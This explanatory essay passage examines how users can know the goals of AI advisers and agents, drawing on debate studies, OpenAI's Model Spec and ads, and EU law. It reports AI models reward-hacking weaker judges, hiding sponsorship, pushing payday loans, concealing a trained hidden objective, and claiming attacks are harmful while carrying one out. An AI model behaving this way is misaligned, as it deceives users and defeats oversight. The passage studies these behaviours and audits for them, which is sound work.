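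Two newer studies recorded people's answers both before and after they heard the advice. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), participants judged factual claims about COVID-19. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. The advisers in the 2026 study were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text.

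| Subject and advisers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, one adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| COVID-19, two opposed advisers | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Science and technology, one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Science and technology, two opposed advisers | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In both studies, people improved only when they heard two sides. The 16-point gain in the second study is less impressive than it looks, because the people who heard debates started below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which left them more room to improve. They finished about 9 points ahead of those who heard one adviser.

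Carro and colleagues found no such reliable benefit when language models acted as judges. Hearing a debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from about 85 to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from about 85 to 79 percent, though the fall was not statistically significant.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They had one model propose a solution to a programming or logic problem, another criticise it, and a weaker model judge whether it was correct. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to verify. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly treated its objections as testimony and checked less than before. A single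 criticism gave almost all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

### What an opponent reveals

The house buyer with a forty-page survey knew that her adviser might want a sale, but not which pages to doubt. Suppose the survey makes 100 claims, one of them is false, and she has time to check three. If she picks three at random, she has a 3 percent chance of finding the false one. Now suppose a second surveyor, who is just as expert but wants her not to buy the house, tells her which three to check. He will include the false one. If all the claims are true, he will still name three, and she will find nothing wrong with them. She can use his advice without trusting either surveyor, as long as she knows that their goals are opposed and can check the claims they disagree about.

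An opponent can also raise things the buyer has never thought of. A rival of the merchant selling poor old wine would have told her about the wine's age. She would not have thought to ask about it, however well she knew the merchant's goal.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave two AI systems exactly opposed goals during training. A model learned to solve mathematics problems, and its reward was the share of votes from a weaker model, the judge, that accepted its solution. When trained alone, it learned to exploit the judge's errors, winning more votes while getting fewer answers right. In another version, the same model also played a critic whose reward was the share of votes against the solution. The judge then stayed accurate for much longer, and the solver's best accuracy was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the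 critic.

### When opponents do not help

If both surveyors use the same faulty damp meter, neither will find the damp. Advisers that are copies of one model, as in the experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, are likely to share many such errors. Shared errors can also limit the benefit of using several language models as judges. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models marked 89.61 percent of answers correctly, against 89.55 percent for the best single model, because the strongest models made mostly the same mistakes. Carro and colleagues found that discussion among seven judges drawn from several models raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 percent, but discussion among seven copies of one model did not help.

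The surveyors may also share a goal. If each earns a fee for every further inspection, they can disagree about the house and still both recommend more inspections, and neither will tell the buyer that she doesn't need them. Two copies of an AI system might similarly argue for opposite answers, as instructed, while sharing a goal that neither has any reason to mention. The experiments with human judges did not test this. They assigned each adviser a side, so the two argued for different answers but could still have had the same goal.

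An argument may also be too complex for the judge to follow. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues examined 12 logic questions that their strongest judge had got wrong and traced 11 of the failures to the judge's own errors in logic. The honest adviser had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case, but the judge failed to use that information. Max was in a similar position when his honest chess adviser told him that taking the rook was a blunder. A dishonest adviser can make this worse by giving a long argument with a mistake that even an honest expert who is sure the conclusion is false may be unable to find.

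Opponents who compete to convince a judge may also learn to exploit its weaknesses. In early versions of the 2026 training experiment, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to impose a word limit, which they admit can stop a critic from fully explaining a real flaw. Concrete evidence seems to guide human judges better than the quality of the argument. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people who cited physical evidence for their verdict tended to be right more often, though the sample was small.

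These difficulties probably grow with the capability gap. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Engels and others that compared four ways for a weaker AI system to oversee a stronger one. For a given gap in ability, debate succeeded most often, but all four methods succeeded less often as the stronger system became more capable.

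## What users of deployed assistants are told about their goals

The judges in the debate experiments could see which answer each adviser had to defend. Users of a phone assistant aren't shown its aims in this way, so they have to learn them from what its developer publishes or is legally required to tell them.

### A developer's published rules

Some developers publish a document describing how their assistants should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told its models to pursue only goals that follow from the Spec and from the instructions given by OpenAI, by the business that built the application, and by the user, in that order of authority. Under the heading "No other objectives", it wrote that a model "must not adopt, optimize for, or directly pursue any additional goals". It ruled out goals including self-preservation and "revenue or upsell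 for OpenAI or other large language model providers". In OpenAI's example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the model should compare the plans and add that the free one may be enough rather than urge her to upgrade.

From this, a ChatGPT user learns the intended direction of the assistant's goal, and that its developer says it has no other goal. She also learns a little about its method. For example, the assistant should assume, unless it has evidence to the contrary, that she has a weak preference for kindness, truth and human flourishing, so she might expect some of its advice to favor these things.

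The ban on revenue goals covers only money for OpenAI and other model providers, so a shop that builds an assistant on OpenAI's model can instruct it to sell the shop's goods. In another of the Spec's examples, a shop tells its assistant not to mention competitors and to steer customers towards its own products, and OpenAI treats following those instructions as correct. Customers usually can't see these instructions. They can guess that a shop's assistant is there to sell, but would find it harder to guess that a general travel planner earns commission from some hotels and not others.

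OpenAI makes stronger promises about its own products. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it commits never to use its own behind-the-scenes instructions to make ChatGPT deliberately less objective. It also says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time in the app that doesn't benefit her. OpenAI revised the Spec again in August. The changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and how assistants describe their own limits, and the list doesn't mention the ban on other objectives.

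### Advertisements beside the answer

ChatGPT began showing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, to adults on its Free and Go plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that "Answers are optimized based on what's most helpful to you." By October, the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

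Each advertisement in ChatGPT appears apart from the answer and is labelled as sponsored. OpenAI chooses it by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past responses to advertisements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* reports that a language model reads the conversation to nominate candidates, but that this selection runs separately from the system that writes replies, so on this account the advertisements don't influence the replies.

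A user can't confirm whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers. If she asked for help with a dinner party and the answer favoured dishes that need a grocery delivery, she would have no answer from a ChatGPT without advertisers to compare it with. She knows far more about any advertisement she sees. She can tell from the label that somebody paid for it and wants her to buy something, and she can look up why it was shown to her.

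The boundary is less clear with "Sponsored Agents", a newer product. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, published in September 2026, announced tests in which a person who clicks an advertisement in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. OpenAI's promise concerns the answers that ChatGPT gives, but the sponsored agent is a different adviser, and the business pays for it. The user can infer from the sponsor's name which way the agent's goal leans, but not what the agent will leave out.

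Advertising policies also change quickly. In February OpenAI said that ads could not appear near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. In August, Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* that OpenAI had begun accepting some health and finance ads, and that its ad rules had changed four times since March. This change concerns which ads OpenAI accepts, so it doesn't show that OpenAI dropped the February restriction on where they appear. But a user who read the rules carefully in the spring could have been wrong about them by the autumn. OpenAI does list the independence of ChatGPT's answers among the things that "will always remain true".

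### Two European laws

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of chatbots and similar systems to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr contrast it with Regulation 2024/900, which requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the sponsor used personal data to target an advertisement, recipients must also be able to learn the main criteria and logic used to select them.

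Suppose a hauliers' association wants a bypass built and runs a chatbot to win over local residents. A resident would learn from an Article 50 notice that she was talking to a machine. She probably knew that already. Nearly everyone in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment did, and 29.5 percent of those who had seen no label later remembered seeing one. If the association bought a political advertisement instead, the resident would learn who had paid for it and could work out that the sponsor wanted the bypass for its lorries. She would learn less if the sponsor had a bland name. The regulation on political advertising doesn't cover chatbots, however, so she would get this fuller disclosure only with the advertisement.

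The table sorts these sources by four things a person might know about an adviser's goal: that the adviser has some purpose besides hers, the direction of that purpose, how the adviser pursues it, and what a particular piece of advice is for.

| Source | Other purpose | Direction | Method | This piece of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 notice | No | No | No | No |
| Notice on a political advertisement | Yes | Often, from the sponsor's name | Only how the sponsor chose its audience | Broadly |
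| "Sponsored" label in ChatGPT | Yes | Yes, a sale | Partly, why it was shown | Yes, for the advertisement only |
| Model Spec | The developer denies one | Stated | Partly | No |

A user who reads everything available still doesn't learn the purpose of an ordinary, unsponsored answer, and can only assume that the assistant's stated general goal applies to it.

### From a stated goal to a known one

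OpenAI says that the Model Spec is partly a target, which its models do not yet fully meet, and that it usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead of the present. It gives four reasons for the gap. Training may lag behind a change in the rules, or may accidentally teach something that conflicts with them. No training can cover every situation. And a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation, much as the program that valued keys did when it reached a place with too many of them.

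OpenAI has also tested how well its models follow the Spec, using scenarios drawn from it. Compliance was 72 percent for GPT-4o, 89 percent for GPT-5 Thinking and 87 percent for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests use a small number of scenarios to cover as many rules as possible, so these figures don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The tests also cover tone and personality, so a model can fail by being too blunt. A user can therefore learn very little from an overall score about whether her assistant has an undisclosed aim.

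A user might instead ask the model what its goals are. In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a model that had attacked a real software project during a security test. When the institute separately asked the model about such an attack, the model often answered that attacking would be harmful. The model in the incident was acting rather than advising, but the result is a reason not to infer a system's goals from its stated opinions. GPT-4o's answer to Thorstad's question about hoarding keys has the same weakness as evidence.

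A company could also misreport its adviser's purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that a disclosure of purpose depends on what the company reports, and they argue that the law should make such disclosures binding and open to audit. Their experiment suggests that companies might not volunteer them because truthful disclosure can hurt their reputation. People who saw the chatbot's instructions judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

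### Giving an assistant a sponsor

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what language models do when their instructions contain a commercial interest. They had 23 models play a flight-booking assistant whose owner earned commission from certain airlines, picked at random in each trial. The instructions encouraged the assistant to favour those airlines but did not strictly require it. In the first experiment, a simulated customer asked for a recommendation, and the assistant had to choose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper unsponsored one. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time.

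In the second experiment, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight. Every model sometimes brought up a sponsored alternative. The researchers found no false statements about prices, durations or stopovers, so a customer who checked those facts would have found nothing wrong. But across the models, about 65 percent of the replies that brought up the sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. In a third test, a customer in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the model had instructions to promote payday lenders when necessary for the customer's benefit.

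| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight | Suggested a payday lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% | 60% or more |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% | 60% or more |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% | 0–1% |

Of these four models, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the sponsored flight least often, but when it mentioned one it almost never disclosed the sponsorship. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended sponsored flights most often and was the most likely to disclose the sponsorship. A customer would therefore have faced less sponsored influence with Claude, but would have had a better chance of recognising it with Grok.

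The owner's interest was the same in every case, but recommendations differed between models, so a customer who knew that interest exactly would still have needed to know which model she was using to predict its recommendation. Models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers whose messages suggested a privileged background (64 percent of the time, on average) than to disadvantaged ones (49 percent). When Wu and colleagues varied the commission from 1 to 20 percent, models responded less consistently to it than to the cost to the customer.

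Instructions to put the customer first did not always work either. Most models shifted as instructed, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90 percent of the time even when told to act only in the customer's interest. If a booking company had published that instruction as its assistant's goal, it would have misled customers without intending to.

The researchers wrote the instructions given to the models in these tests. The results don't show that ChatGPT's advertisements affect its answers, and developers have since released newer models. The customers were also simulated, so nobody knows how many real ones would have bought the more expensive ticket.

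### Searching for hidden objectives

Wu and colleagues knew what interest to look for because they had put it there. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) studied the harder case in which the investigators don't know. Working with Anthropic, they trained a model to favour whatever the automated scoring systems used in training supposedly rate highly, even where users would not want it. For example, the systems supposedly rate recipes with chocolate more highly, so the model added chocolate to dishes where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to admit its objective when asked.

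Four teams then tried to discover the objective within three days. Three could examine the model's internal workings and its training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, as an ordinary user does, and failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure might be partly due to the team itself. The successful teams also had the advantage of training data that included documents describing the scoring systems' supposed preferences. Real auditors might find no such documents if a model had picked up its goal by accident.

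Anthropic later gave the same task to an AI investigator, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The investigator identified the objective in about 13 percent of single attempts, and about 42 percent when another system pooled the findings of many investigations. Pooling can make up for an unreliable investigator, but this investigator, too, had tools for looking inside the model.

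A user has no such access and depends on people who do. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November 2026, describes how four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) have begun to evaluate the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of OpenAI's models. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under rules about conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. A favourable assessment would give a user more reason to believe a stated goal than the statement alone. It would not show whether the assistant in a shop's app had been told to push the shop's own brand, because someone other than OpenAI adds those instructions later.

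### What a user can do about it

The simplest step is to ask the assistant for its reasons, but questions about its motives or surroundings may not help. When *AdExchanger* asked ChatGPT in February where its advertisements were, OpenAI said the chatbot's answer was wrong (*I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*). A model that writes replies separately from the system that selects advertisements may have little information about that system. A traveller would do better to ask for every available flight with its price, because she can check the prices, and most of the newer models in the booking experiment rarely or never hid them.

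She can also consult a second assistant, preferably one whose owner earns nothing from the same airlines. Just switching models would be less reliable, because most of the models Wu and colleagues tested tended to favour a sponsor when they had one.

ChatGPT's settings let users dismiss advertisements, delete their advertising data and turn personalisation off. Users can avoid advertisements altogether by paying for a higher plan or by accepting fewer messages a day on the free plan. These options change the advertisements users see. OpenAI promises that advertisements don't affect ChatGPT's answers, but it has not said that these settings would protect the answers if that promise failed.

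People can use any of these means only if they notice that there is something to contest. *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (Tang and Shin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 179 people did everyday tasks with one of three chatbots. One had no advertisements, one worked them into its replies without saying so, and one labelled them. Half of the people who saw labelled advertisements reported not noticing any advertising language. The advertisements made the chatbot 3 to 4 percent worse at many tasks, yet many participants preferred the replies with advertisements and found them friendlier and more helpful. Some said they had "outsourced" their decisions to the chatbot.

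Tang and Shin advise users to look for labels, to be suspicious of little-known brands and to watch for sudden changes of tone. Labels are the most reliable of these signs, and federal rules in the United States require them. The other two help users spot clumsy advertising, but famous brands can also pay for mentions, and a capable assistant can advertise without changing its tone.

There is little evidence from ordinary use. In March OpenAI reported "low dismissal rates" for its advertisements and no effect on its measures of trust. Users may rarely dismiss the advertisements because they find them useful or harmless, or because they don't notice them. The rates also don't show whether users who dismissed an advertisement went on to choose differently.

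Complaints can have an effect, though usually not for the person complaining. OpenAI says it has made many changes to the Model Spec in response to public feedback. Published rules make it easier to complain. If ChatGPT urges a user to upgrade, she can cite the passage that forbids it, but she has no such passage to cite against a shop's assistant whose instructions she has never seen.

### When the assistant also acts

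Someone who only receives advice can always choose not to follow it, but an assistant that can act on her accounts may choose and buy in one step. OpenAI's personal agents, Dots, can make purchases with a card the user has stored. OpenAI's *Release notes* (2026) warn that approving a purchase doesn't by itself confirm the order, and advise users to check the merchant's confirmation after checkout.

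The Model Spec has the user and the assistant agree beforehand on which tasks the assistant may take on, how much money and time it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. In OpenAI's example, a user wants a business trip to London booked through her travel account. Before booking anything, the assistant proposes non-stop flights from San Francisco, three nights near Canary Wharf, a budget of $4,000 and a deadline of 24 hours, and asks her to confirm. The assistant must keep to the agreed limits even if it thinks exceeding them would be better for the user. It should also prefer easily reversible steps.

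Limits of this kind stop an agent from doing what the user has ruled out, but they leave it free to choose among everything she has allowed. Suppose two hotels near Canary Wharf fit her budget and would suit her equally well, one costing $600 for the three nights and the other $900. An agent with an undisclosed reason to prefer the second could book it without breaking any of her conditions. The booking assistants that Wu and colleagues tested interrupted the customer to suggest the sponsored flight, so she could refuse it. An agent that booked the hotel without asking would not give her that chance, and she might never learn that the cheaper one had a room.

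She could require the agent to ask before each purchase and show her the alternatives. But OpenAI warns that requests to confirm trivial steps may teach people to approve everything automatically. So she has to decide in advance which choices to review, and she would decide better if she knew where the agent's interests differed from hers. If she knew that the agent's owner earned commission on hotels but not flights, she could let the agent book the flights and choose the hotel herself.
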